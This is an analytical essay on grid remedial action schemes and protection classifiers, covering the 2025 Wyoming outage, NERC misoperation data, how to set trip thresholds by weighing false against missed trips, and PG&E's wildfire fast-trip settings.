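The utility PacifiCorp has run a remedial action scheme at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming since 2009. Fan, Barrett and colleagues (2019) describe its logic in *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization*. The scheme reads the station's output, the flows on nearby corridors and the status of voltage-support equipment. It matches these readings to one of more than 600 network states that engineers have studied, then looks up the coefficients for that state. It uses them to calculate an arming level for each of 33 possible events, such as the loss of a line.

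If one of these events happens while the flow is above its arming level, the scheme calculates how much generation to disconnect, selects the generating units to trip, and switches in voltage-support equipment at nearby substations. The control is open-loop, so the scheme carries out its planned action without feedback on how the grid responds.

When the scheme is working, the corridor west of the station can carry 2,400 MW. Otherwise, the station has to cut its output to 1,300 MW.

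### What a wrong answer does at each step

Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 1,000 MW, carry a total of 1,500 MW away from a group of power stations. A scheme arms when the total exceeds 1,000 MW. If it is armed and either line trips, it disconnects 500 MW of generation, which leaves the other line at its rating.

| Step | Wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arming | "Not needed" at 1,500 MW | No immediate effect; if a line trips, the other carries 150% of its rating |
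| Arming | "Needed" at 800 MW | No immediate effect; if a line trips, the scheme disconnects 500 MW that the other line could have carried |
| Detecting the event | "Line lost" when both are in service | The scheme disconnects 500 MW at once |
| Detecting the event | "No event" when a line has tripped | The other line carries 150% of its rating |
| Choosing the action | Disconnect only 200 MW | The other line carries 130% of its rating |
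| Choosing the action | Disconnect 1,000 MW | The other line is safe, but the grid loses 500 MW more than necessary |

A false detection causes an unneeded action only if the scheme is armed at the time. If it is armed for 10 percent of the year, nine out of ten false detections at random times have no effect. An attacker could make an unneeded action more likely by waiting for high flows. The scheme can also fail to act when it should, and a failure at any one of the three steps is enough to cause this. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of failing when the scheme should act, the overall chance of failure is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent.

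A large grid can usually absorb the unneeded loss of 500 MW. Generators in the western grid must together supply at least 1,420 MW for each 0.1 Hz that frequency falls, according to *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), a joint report by NERC and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability in western North America. Losing 500 MW would therefore lower frequency by roughly 0.035 Hz, far too little to disconnect customers automatically. The same loss would be much more serious on a small or isolated grid.

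Unnecessary trips also cost money. Fan and colleagues cite a 2011 technical review that found significant costs in restoring generation after unnecessary trips at Jim Bridger. If the scheme sheds load, the customers it disconnects bear the cost directly.

A scheme that can either trip generation or shed load could also take the wrong action. If its model misclassified the loss of a region's imports as a loss of exports, the scheme could disconnect power stations and deepen the shortage.

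### What the rules require before a scheme may act

North American rules treat both kinds of error as design problems. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), standard PRC-012-2, requires the owner of a new scheme to give the reliability coordinator the scheme's detection logic, settings, planned actions and supporting studies. The coordinator checks whether the timing and arming conditions are suitable, whether the scheme could interfere with other protection, and what would happen if it acted needlessly or failed to act. The owner must resolve any reliability issue before the scheme enters service.

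The standard sets a separate test for each error, assuming that one component goes wrong:

- If the malfunction makes the scheme act needlessly, the grid must remain stable and within its equipment and voltage limits, without cascading.
- If the component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements that apply to the event.

Schemes with limited impact are exempt from these tests, but only if neither error could contribute to cascading, instability or certain other serious conditions. One example is a scheme that prevents a line overload that would affect only a small area.

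Planners must repeat the evaluation at least every five years. Owners must test most schemes at least every six years and normally have 120 days to analyse any operation or failure to operate.

The first test should rule out a cascade from a single needless action if the utility treats the classifier as one component and studies its worst possible output. The second test gives weaker protection. Two detectors running the same model would pass it, as duplicate relays would, even though one attack might fool both detectors.

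A learned model would also complicate NERC's rule on changes to a scheme. The rule requires a new review when an owner changes the scheme's logic, but not when the owner only changes a pickup level, for example by lowering an arming level from 500 to 450 MW. Retraining a model that detects line outages arguably changes the logic. A model that calculates the arming level might change it every few minutes without triggering a new review, so reviewers would need to approve the range of levels it may set as well as the model itself.

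### Learned and PMU-driven schemes in 2025 and 2026

The Jim Bridger research shows one way that machine learning could influence arming without controlling a scheme directly. Engineers had set the coefficients from experience and manual tuning. Fan and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), built a prototype that estimates them from simulations. In its simplest form, the model is a weighted sum:

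L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where L is the arming level, the x values are measurements such as power flows and voltages, and the b values are the learned coefficients. If b₁ is 0.5, a false increase of 100 MW in x₁ raises the arming level by 50 MW. An attacker could exploit that relationship whether a model or an engineer had chosen the coefficient.

The evidence for the prototype is thin. The researchers selected 295 starting cases, but only 116 were ready for full simulation, and they had 100 candidate measurements. With so few cases per measurement, a model can easily fit chance patterns. Linear regression performed better than a neural network, which the researchers attribute to the shortage of data. They also note that nobody could test new coefficients in live operation without building a separate scheme.

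PNNL's *TRAST Accomplishments* reports that the laboratory demonstrated the tool with PacifiCorp and Idaho Power and received a US patent in June 2021. Neither fact shows that a utility uses the learned coefficients in a working scheme.

Schemes driven by PMUs are further advanced. In *Enhancing South Australia's Grid Resilience Through Synchrophasor Measurements*, Norris, Khan and colleagues mention an operational system in Iceland and describe a related design for South Australia. The state will have two alternating-current links to its neighbours, and losing one during heavy transfers could destabilise the other.

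One part of the South Australian scheme arms according to the power flow before an event and trips load or generation when it detects the loss of a link. Another part uses data from 28 PMUs to respond to the condition of the grid, whatever the cause. This second part changes the output of large batteries at its first set of thresholds and disconnects load or generators at the next set. Engineers set these thresholds, so the scheme does not rely on a learned classifier.

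Its estimate of a power shortage combines imports with the rate at which frequency is changing:

P = −P_import + k × H × R

Here H is the region's inertia, R is the rate of change of frequency, and k converts their product to megawatts. Suppose South Australia is importing nothing when a 300 MW power station fails. At first, imports are close to zero, but frequency is falling fast enough to make the last term −300 MW. Moments later, imports have risen to 200 MW, frequency is falling more slowly, and the last term is −100 MW. The total is −300 MW both times, so the scheme can estimate the loss before imports finish rising.

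False measurements could make this calculation wrong even though it uses no classifier. If altered data showed a steady frequency, the last term would be zero and the scheme would detect the shortage only as imports rose. The scheme combines measurements from several PMUs in each region, which limits the influence of any one. It also runs at two sites, either of which can trigger an action. Both sites receive data from the same PMUs, so the second adds little protection against altered data.

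Norris and colleagues, who work for the supplier, GE Vernova, and the transmission company ElectraNet, report on the design and its testing, not its performance in service. *Managing South Australia's Power System Under Non-Credible Contingencies with two AC Interconnectors* (Perera, Klingenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes work to deploy and commission schemes across three states while construction of the new link continued.

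The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) currently limits flow on the existing link so that the state can withstand the link's sudden loss. *System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect* (2026) says AEMO will lift these limits in most circumstances once the new link's second stage is complete. Higher flows would leave a larger imbalance for the schemes to correct if a link tripped.

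None of these accounts describes a learned model that arms or triggers a scheme in service, but they cover only a few schemes, so others may use one.

### Wyoming, 13 November 2025

An outage in Wyoming shows what can happen when the grid needs a scheme that is not armed. WECC and NERC trace the outage to problems with communication, procedures and analysis tools. It did not involve an attack or a learned model.

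Wyoming produces about 12 times as much energy as it uses. Two 500 kV lines carry much of the surplus away from Aeolus, a substation in the south of the state. PacifiCorp's scheme there trips wind generation if either line is lost. On 13 November, staff planned to take one of these lines, Aeolus–Clover, out of service to switch equipment connected to it. Seven 230 kV lines and a direct-current link in the region were already out for other work.

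The switching was due at 08:00, but the field crew was not available until noon, when wind generation was forecast to be more than 1,000 MW higher. The previous day's studies had found no problem with the outage at 08:00, but they were a poor guide to conditions at noon.

That morning, the reliability coordinator RC West calculated that wind output should be cut by about 820 MW, from 3,300 to 2,500 MW, if the outage overlapped with one on a neighbouring system. The neighbour returned its equipment to service at 11:56, and RC West told PacifiCorp that it could hold off on the reductions in progress. PacifiCorp took this to mean that no reduction was necessary, but RC West still expected one before the line was taken out of service.

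Before the switching, PacifiCorp followed its operating manual and effectively disarmed the scheme by raising its arming level above the actual flow. Staff didn't want the scheme to trip wind generation when they opened the line, because someone would then have had to reset equipment by hand at the power stations.

The procedure included a substitute for the scheme. Staff ran contingency analysis software, which simulates the loss of each important element, with the scheme unable to act. If the results showed a problem, staff would reduce generation in the simulation until the problem disappeared, then make the same reduction on the real grid. This time the software raised no alarm, so they made no reduction.

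At 12:43:34 an operator opened the line. The remaining 500 kV line took on more power than the area's reactive supply could support, and voltage at Aeolus fell to 28 percent of normal in about a third of a second. Relays tripped that line, then 13 more lines at 230 and 115 kV, responding as designed to the very low voltage.

Northeast Wyoming and part of South Dakota had separated from the western grid just over 0.6 seconds after the first breaker opened. The isolated area had about 4,500 MW of generation but only 1,000 MW of demand. Its frequency reached 62.76 Hz, and the area collapsed within six seconds of the switching. In all, the grid lost about 4,853 MW of generation, 1,120 MW of demand and 33 transmission lines. More than 250,000 customers lost power, some for as long as 9.5 hours.

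The rest of the western grid stayed in service. Its frequency fell to 59.758 Hz and recovered in about six minutes, helped by batteries. During restoration of the affected area, PacifiCorp re-energised the neighbouring Black Hills Energy system without warning. Black Hills staff did not notice immediately because their display showed lines as in service whenever the breakers were closed. That area lost power again at 14:18.

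A generator at the Dave Johnston power station had slowed to about 3 revolutions a minute but was still connected when operators restored voltage to its busbar. Current from the grid drove it as a motor for about two minutes and badly damaged it. Bleizeffer (2026) reports in *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* that the unit, which supplied about 300 MW, was still out of service in July 2026.

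### Three control rooms, three different pictures

PacifiCorp's software had calculated a voltage of only 450 kV at Aeolus after the loss of the line, low enough to count as a violation. Nobody had enabled the low-voltage alarms for these busbars when they entered service in 2020. The calculation also overestimated the grid's strength, because 43 percent of the generating units in the model lacked proper limits on reactive power and could supply more of it than real units could.

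RC West and SPP, the reliability coordinator for the neighbouring area, ran their own analyses.

| Control room | Scheme's action in its analysis | Predicted effect of losing the line | Why it did not stop the switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCorp | None | Low voltage, but no alarm | Staff believed the result was clear |
| RC West | None | Low voltage, and later no solution at all | Staff doubted the result and did not know that the scheme was disarmed |
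| SPP | Trips wind generation | No problem | Staff could not see the arming status and assumed the scheme was available |

RC West therefore had a valid warning. But its software had failed to solve contingencies in the area about 64 times in the previous two months, and offline studies had found no real problem on those occasions. An engineer was still looking into the latest results when PacifiCorp opened the line. The only sign on RC West's display that the scheme was disarmed was a small box changing from solid to empty, with no alarm.

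SPP's result suggests that an armed scheme might have prevented the collapse. That evidence is limited because contingency analysis usually calculates conditions after the grid has settled. At Aeolus, the scheme would have had to disconnect wind generation within a fraction of a second. Reducing wind output before the switching would have avoided the need to act so quickly.

### What a fooled arming model could repeat

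A model that wrongly output "not needed" would leave a scheme disarmed, as PacifiCorp's raised setting did. PacifiCorp's staff knew they had disarmed the scheme and tried to check that the grid could manage without it. The attack could be worse in one respect, because operators who believed the scheme was armed would have no reason to make that check, and software that treated it as available, as SPP's did, would reinforce their mistake.

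But disarming a scheme does no damage until the grid needs it. Suppose unexpected outages of the relevant lines occur at random, twice a year on average. If an attacker keeps the scheme disarmed for one hour, the chance of an outage in that time is about 0.02 percent. Over a month, it is about 15 percent. Planned switching makes the outage certain, so staff should confirm the arming status from an independent source immediately before they open a line.

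A fixed rule could limit the danger at other times by raising an alarm if the measured flow was above the highest arming level that engineers consider safe and the scheme was not armed. The utility could also let the model arm the scheme below that level, but require it to be armed whenever the flow was above it. A fooled model could then still cause unneeded trips after a line outage, but it could not disarm the scheme at high flow unless the attacker also altered the measurement that the rule used.

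After the outage, RC West listed a top-priority alarm for certain changes in scheme status as one of its improvements. PacifiCorp listed a review of its schemes to end reliance on manually raised arming limits. A scheme that stays armed may trip wind farms during planned work unless staff reduce generation first.

A utility might try to solve that problem with a classifier that distinguishes planned switching from an unexpected outage and blocks the scheme during planned work. In Wyoming, blocking the scheme would have been the wrong action even if the classifier had correctly labeled the event "planned switching", because the remaining line had to carry the same power whatever the reason for opening the breaker.

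## Comparing the two errors and choosing a threshold

Owners of protection equipment in North America have to report its misoperations. Their reports show how often false and missed trips happen when nobody is attacking the grid. An engineer who can also estimate the harm from each error can use the frequencies and harms to work out how sure a classifier should be before it signals a trip. These frequencies don't apply during an attack, so the engineer also needs to know the worst result an attacker could achieve at each threshold.

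### What the misoperation records show

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 protection operations in 2024, a misoperation rate of 5.6 percent. Most misoperations are unnecessary trips. Sticht's *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2021) analyses misoperation reports from 2016 to 2020.

| Type of misoperation | Share of reports |
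|---|---|
| Unnecessary trip during a fault on other equipment | 52.35% |
| Unnecessary trip with no fault | 43.15% |
| Failure to trip during a fault | 2.42% |
| Slow trip during a fault | 1.24% |
| Other | 0.84% |

Unnecessary trips of both kinds make up 95.5 percent of the total, and failures to trip and slow trips make up the other 4.5 percent. The two groups would cause equal total harm if the average failure to trip or slow trip were about 21 times as harmful as the average unnecessary trip.

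WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 misoperations in western North America in the last quarter of 2025. Six of them, or 11 percent, were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, more than in a typical quarter. WECC considers these more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault lasts longer than intended and remote protection has to clear it.

The records understate how often individual devices miss a fault. NERC counts a failure to trip only if all the protection on a piece of equipment fails together. If one relay misses a fault and its duplicate clears the fault on time, the owner has no misoperation to report, so an attack that fooled only one relay would not appear in the records. NERC also counts repeated misoperations of the same protection within 24 hours as one, so ten false trips of a line in a day would appear as a single case.

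The imbalance is also partly due to design, since letting either of two relays trip a line favours dependability over security. The number of missed trips is low partly because engineers work to prevent them, so it is weak evidence of how often a classifier working alone would miss a fault.

The overall misoperation rate is also a poor guide to harm, as Hanson (2024) explains in *Misoperations Severity Index*, a WECC presentation. An unnecessary trip with no fault is a misoperation almost by definition, so the rate for that category is close to 100 percent. When a relay fails to trip during a fault, other relays operate correctly to clear it, and those correct operations lower the rate. A missed trip that disconnects four healthy lines can therefore produce a lower misoperation rate than one that disconnects two.

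### Scoring the harm

NERC and the regional bodies now also give each misoperation a score for its likely effect on the grid. NERC's *Misoperations Impact Score* sets out the formula:

score = 0.3 × voltage + 0.2 × equipment + 0.1 × cause + 0.4 × category

Each term is a weight multiplied by a factor of at most 1 from a fixed list. For a 500 kV line that misoperates because of an equipment failure, the first three terms are 0.3 × 1, 0.2 × 0.667 and 0.1 × 0.5, which add up to about 0.48. The category of error determines the rest of the sum.

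| Error on the 500 kV line | Category factor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary trip with no fault | 0.333 | 0.62 |
| Unnecessary trip during a fault elsewhere | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Failure to trip, or slow trip, during a fault | 1.0 | 0.88 |

The generator in ReliabilityFirst's region that failed to trip during a fault in 2024 scored 0.94. Its 345 kV connection had a lower voltage factor than a 500 kV connection would. But generators have the highest equipment factor, and the formula weights human error more heavily than equipment failure.

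A line's voltage can matter more than the type of error. When the equipment cause is the same, a failure to trip during a fault on a 138 kV line scores 0.73, slightly less than an unnecessary trip during a fault on the 500 kV line.

These factors rank misoperations but do not measure damage. NERC took them from existing regional calculations and adjusted them after a review. The formula leaves out how much power the line was carrying and what backup it had, so a false trip that blacked out a country, as in Chile in 2025, could score the same 0.62 as one on a quiet night.

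### A rule for when to trip

Suppose a classifier estimates that the probability of a fault is p. Let F be the cost of a false trip and M the cost of a missed one, in the same units. If the breaker trips, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because tripping is a mistake only when there is no fault. If it stays closed, the expected cost is p × M. Tripping is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

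which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

NERC's category factors are 0.333 for an unnecessary trip without a fault and 1 for a failure to trip during a fault, which gives a threshold of 0.333 / (0.333 + 1), or 0.25. A false trip during a nearby fault has a factor of 0.667, which raises the threshold to 0.40. Because the factors are only ranks, 0.25 illustrates the calculation and is not a recommended setting.

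| Cost of a missed trip compared with a false one | Trip when the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 0.91 |
| The same | 0.50 |
| 3 times as much | 0.25 |
| 10 times as much | 0.09 |
| 100 times as much | 0.01 |

M should include only the harm that the classifier could have prevented. Suppose an uncleared fault does 100 times as much harm as a false trip, but a separate relay clears 99 percent of faults without the classifier's help. On average, a miss by the classifier then does as much harm as a false trip (0.01 × 100 = 1), and the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.50. This calculation no longer holds if an attacker can also fool the relay.

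A detector that gives an answer every 2.5 milliseconds can wait for the next one, so not tripping yet may only delay the response to a fault briefly. If that delay does a tenth as much harm as a false trip, the threshold for tripping immediately is 0.91, even though missing the fault altogether would be far worse. Waiting is a poor choice if the next answer is likely to be wrong too, as it would be during a sustained attack.

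The rule also requires p to be a realistic probability for the line in service. Developers train detectors on data full of faults, but a line that has three faults a year, each lasting a tenth of a second, is faulted for only about one hundred-millionth of the time. For the probability of a fault to reach 0.25, the measurements must be roughly 35 million times as likely during a fault as at a harmless moment. A strong short circuit can provide such evidence, but a faint irregularity in the current may not, even if the model's output is 0.9.

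### Similar scores, very different numbers of missed trips

The 2026 study by Oelhaf and colleagues shows how much depends on the threshold. They tested three trained detectors on 9,022 simulated faults. A gradient-boosted tree, which combines many small decision trees, and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, used the same 304 calculated features. The third detector, a convolutional neural network, used the raw waveforms. For comparison, they also tested a basic rule that responds to imbalance between the three phases.

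Each detector's main score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen faulted moment above a randomly chosen harmless one. All three trained detectors scored above 0.999. The researchers then allowed each detector at most 1 false trip per 1,000 harmless decisions. They used a separate part of the data to choose each detector's threshold, picking the one that missed the fewest faulted moments within that limit. They then tested it on faults not used in training or in choosing the threshold.

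The table gives the share of decisions during established faults that were wrongly "no fault", at the original budget and at two tighter ones.

| Detector | Headline score | Missed at 1 in 1,000 | Missed at 1 in 10,000 | Missed at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 0.195% | 1.575% |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 0.039% | 3.128% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 16.13% | 45.87% |
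| Phase-imbalance rule | 0.96966 | 38.29% | 77.73% | 94.41% |

At the original budget, logistic regression missed about 280 times as many faulted moments as the tree, although their headline scores differed by only 0.0007. A buyer who compared only those scores could treat the two models as equivalent.

Tightening the budget tenfold reduced the share of simulations with at least one false output after the fault had cleared. For the tree, that share fell from 11.3 to 1.6 percent, but the missed-trip rate rose 28-fold. For the neural network, the share fell from 12.7 to 2.1 percent, and the missed-trip rate rose only about fivefold. The network missed the fewest faulted moments at the middle budget, but the tree missed the fewest at the tightest, so a utility should choose the budget before it chooses the model.

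The results for the tightest budgets are imprecise because each threshold depended on at most three false outputs in the data used to set it. Even at the original budget, the false-trip rate on new faults exceeded the budget in 17 of 60 tests, reaching up to 1.9 times the budget.

A classifier can also miss individual decisions and still detect the fault. The tree and the neural network both signalled every fault within 40 milliseconds, and logistic regression failed to do so for only 0.23 percent of faults. But in 11.1 percent of simulations, logistic regression signalled a fault and then withdrew the signal while the fault was still present. That could leave the breaker closed if its logic required several fault signals in a row.

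All three trained detectors missed faults most often when fault resistance was highest. The simulated faults had a resistance of at most 10 ohms, so the study offers little guidance on a conductor lying on dry ground, where the resistance can be many times higher. The phase-imbalance rule failed to detect the fault in 98.6 percent of decisions during balanced three-phase faults, but it is not suited to detecting faults of that type. Its poor result is therefore not evidence that learned detectors outperform a complete conventional relay.

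The simulations also cover too little time to establish how often a detector would trip falsely in service. Each lasts one second, so all 9,022 total about two and a half hours of grid operation, whereas a utility might want no more than one false trip in several decades. They also leave out harmless disturbances such as energising a transformer, which can resemble a fault and would be an important test of security.

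### What changes when someone chooses the error

In ordinary operation, engineers can estimate the yearly harm from each kind of error by multiplying the number of errors by the average harm each one causes. An attacker, however, chooses which error to cause and can wait until it would do the most damage. A detector that normally misses 0.007 percent of faulted moments might miss all of them during an attack.

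Suppose a false trip on a line causes 1 unit of harm during 99 percent of the year and 1,000 units during the other 1 percent, when the grid is stressed. A missed trip always causes 30 units. The average false trip then causes about 11 units, and the rule gives a threshold of 11/41, or 0.27. If the attacker waits for a stressed hour, the false trip causes 1,000 units, and the threshold for that hour should be 1,000/1,030, or 0.97.

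Choosing the moment helps an attacker more with false trips than with masked faults, because a fault has to exist before anyone can mask it. If a line has three faults a year at random times, one will fall in the stressed 1 percent of the time only about once in 33 years. Storms make this more frequent because they bring many faults together, often when the grid is already under strain.

The threshold also affects which error an attacker can cause. Suppose a classifier gives harmless measurements a score of at most 0.1 and real faults at least 0.8. The table shows what happens if an attacker can shift any score up or down by 0.3 or by 0.5.

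| Threshold | Errors possible with a shift of 0.3 | Errors possible with a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | False trip | False trip |
| 0.45 | Neither | False trip and missed trip |
| 0.70 | Missed trip | Missed trip |

The middle threshold is the safest against the weaker attacker but allows both errors against the stronger one. A threshold of 0.25 or 0.70 rules out one of the two errors even against the stronger attacker. If the attacker could move any score to 0 or 1, no threshold would help, and protection would depend on the relays around the classifier.

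A utility would have to test its own model to establish these limits. Oelhaf and colleagues measured how far each score was from the threshold but caution that this distance does not measure resistance to altered inputs. A tiny change in the measurements can produce a large change in the score. Hiding an event and inventing one can also require changes of different sizes, as Cheng and colleagues found with PMU classifiers.

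The worst case alone should not determine the threshold, since a threshold chosen for a rare attack also causes more ordinary errors every year. Suppose a higher threshold adds 2 units of harm a year through missed trips but would prevent an attack that does 1,000 units of harm. The higher threshold is worthwhile if the chance of that attack is above 0.2 percent a year. Nobody can estimate that chance accurately, but an engineer may be able to judge whether it is likely to be above 0.2 percent.

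### The case for favouring dependability

A grid that is N-1 secure can withstand one false trip, and operators can often reverse it within minutes. A masked fault may outlast the critical clearing time, and backup protection usually disconnects more equipment to clear it. On these grounds, a detector should trip when its classification is uncertain.

NERC's weights support this position, although one of its examples makes the difference look larger than it is. NERC contrasts a relay's failure to trip during a storm, which means a whole 500–765 kV busbar has to be disconnected, with a needless trip of one 100–199 kV circuit on a clear day. With the causes NERC describes, the formula gives about 0.97 for the first and 0.47 for the second. Because the two cases also differ in voltage, equipment and cause, the earlier comparison of 0.88 with 0.62 better isolates the effect of the type of error.

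The argument for setting a classifier to trip readily is weaker on lines where a second fast relay would clear the fault anyway, because the setting adds false trips there and prevents few missed trips. The argument is strongest where the classifier is the only device that could detect the fault in time.

### The case for favouring security on a stressed grid

The argument that a false trip is tolerable depends on the grid having spare capacity. When there is none, a misoperation can cut power to customers, as ReliabilityFirst warns.

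In two of the largest North American blackouts, relays started or helped spread the outage. Sticht reports that the 1965 blackout, which left about 30 million people without power, began when a relay with a faulty setting tripped a 230 kV line. In 2003, distance relays with long reach helped spread the outage by tripping lines as conditions worsened. Neither blackout involved an attack or machine learning.

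More recent figures also link misoperations to serious events, though less directly. NERC found misoperations in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events it analysed in 2024, and in 46 of 70 the year before. These counts include missed trips, and a misoperation may have played only a small part in an event. The counts are a reason to take false trips seriously, but a poor measure of how often one leads to a blackout.

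Spare capacity was a less safe assumption in 2025. Utility Dive reports that NERC found power stations' forced outage rate rose to 9.2 percent that year, after rarely exceeding 8 percent, and that operators' available reserves were shrinking. A shortage of generation leaves operators fewer ways to relieve an overloaded line after a false trip, although it does not by itself cause the overload.

Which error matters more depends on the line. Security should usually come first on a heavily loaded corridor with a second relay that the same attack cannot reach, because that relay limits the harm from a missed trip. Dependability should come first beside a power station where backup would be too slow and only the classifier can detect some faults. If a false trip and a missed trip would both be dangerous, changing the threshold only exchanges one serious risk for the other. The utility would do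 better to add an independent relay or reduce the power flow.

### How wildfire risk changes the weights

With its fast-trip settings, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, accepts more outages to avoid missed faults. When fire risk is high, the utility makes the protection on its distribution lines more sensitive. The equipment then disconnects a line within a tenth of a second of detecting a fault, which gives an arc or fallen wire little time to ignite vegetation. The settings change ordinary protection and don't involve a learned classifier, and the outages they cause are not attacks.

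PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. It tried the settings on about half of its high-risk territory in 2021 and extended them to the rest in 2022. PG&E says the programme now covers 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers.

*Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) estimates the effect by comparing high-risk days before and after the change on circuits with similar underlying fire risk. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) and PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) give other estimates.

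| Source | What it measures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues | Chance that a circuit starts a fire through contact with vegetation on a high-risk day | 82% (likely range 67–90%) |
| Filsinger Energy Partners | Ignitions prevented by the fast-trip programmes | 65% |
| PG&E | Reportable ignitions in high-risk districts in 2025, compared with the three years before full use of the settings | About 58% |

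The last figure is a fall to 57 ignitions, the fewest since PG&E's first full year of records in 2015. It is the weakest evidence about the settings, because weather and PG&E's other fire-prevention work also affected the total. Warner and colleagues controlled for differences in fire risk, but their estimate covers only fires started by vegetation. All three sources still find a large benefit.

Under these settings, customers lose power without warning, and in 2025 the average interruption lasted 137 minutes for each affected customer. Filsinger Energy Partners confirm that the programmes lead to larger outage impacts, although over the past few years PG&E has cut the average number of customers affected by each outage by 15 percent and the average duration by 29 percent. Staff at CPUC (2025), the state's utility regulator, note that it has given utilities only limited formal guidance on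 the settings.

Many of these outages follow a real fault rather than a false trip, but the faster device may disconnect a whole circuit before a fuse closer to the fault can isolate one branch. PG&E has adjusted the settings to reduce false tripping and added detectors for fallen conductors to about 2,000 devices. It estimates that the detectors probably prevented 45 ignitions in 2025.

The threshold rule shows why the settings change with the weather. Suppose a false trip on one circuit costs customers $50,000. On a wet day, a missed fault costs $150,000 in damage and danger to people nearby, so the threshold is 0.25. On a dry, windy day, the same missed fault also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire that causes $1 billion in damage. That adds $1 million to its expected cost and lowers the threshold to 50,000/1,200,000, or about 0.04. Tripping on weak evidence therefore makes sense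 only on the dry day, even though the classifier and the electrical fault are the same on both days.

Warner and colleagues compared real outage costs with the buildings saved from fire. They assigned different outage costs to different groups, including people who depend on powered medical devices. Fast-trip settings saved buildings at much lower cost than clearing extra vegetation or burying lines. The comparison leaves out deaths and smoke, and including them would increase the estimated benefit of preventing any fire.

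This preference also holds for an attack on a single circuit. A false trip would disconnect a few hundred to a few thousand customers, whereas a masked fault on a dry day could start a fire that a relay cannot stop. The comparison changes if one attack can trip many circuits at once. Under the same cost assumptions, 100 false trips would cost at least $5 million, and more if hospitals, water pumps or emergency communications lost power together.

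Raising the threshold on every circuit would be a poor response because it would leave more real faults connected on the most dangerous days. An alarm for an unusual number of simultaneous trip signals would address the problem more directly. It should alert people without blocking the trips, since a windstorm can cause real faults on many circuits at once.
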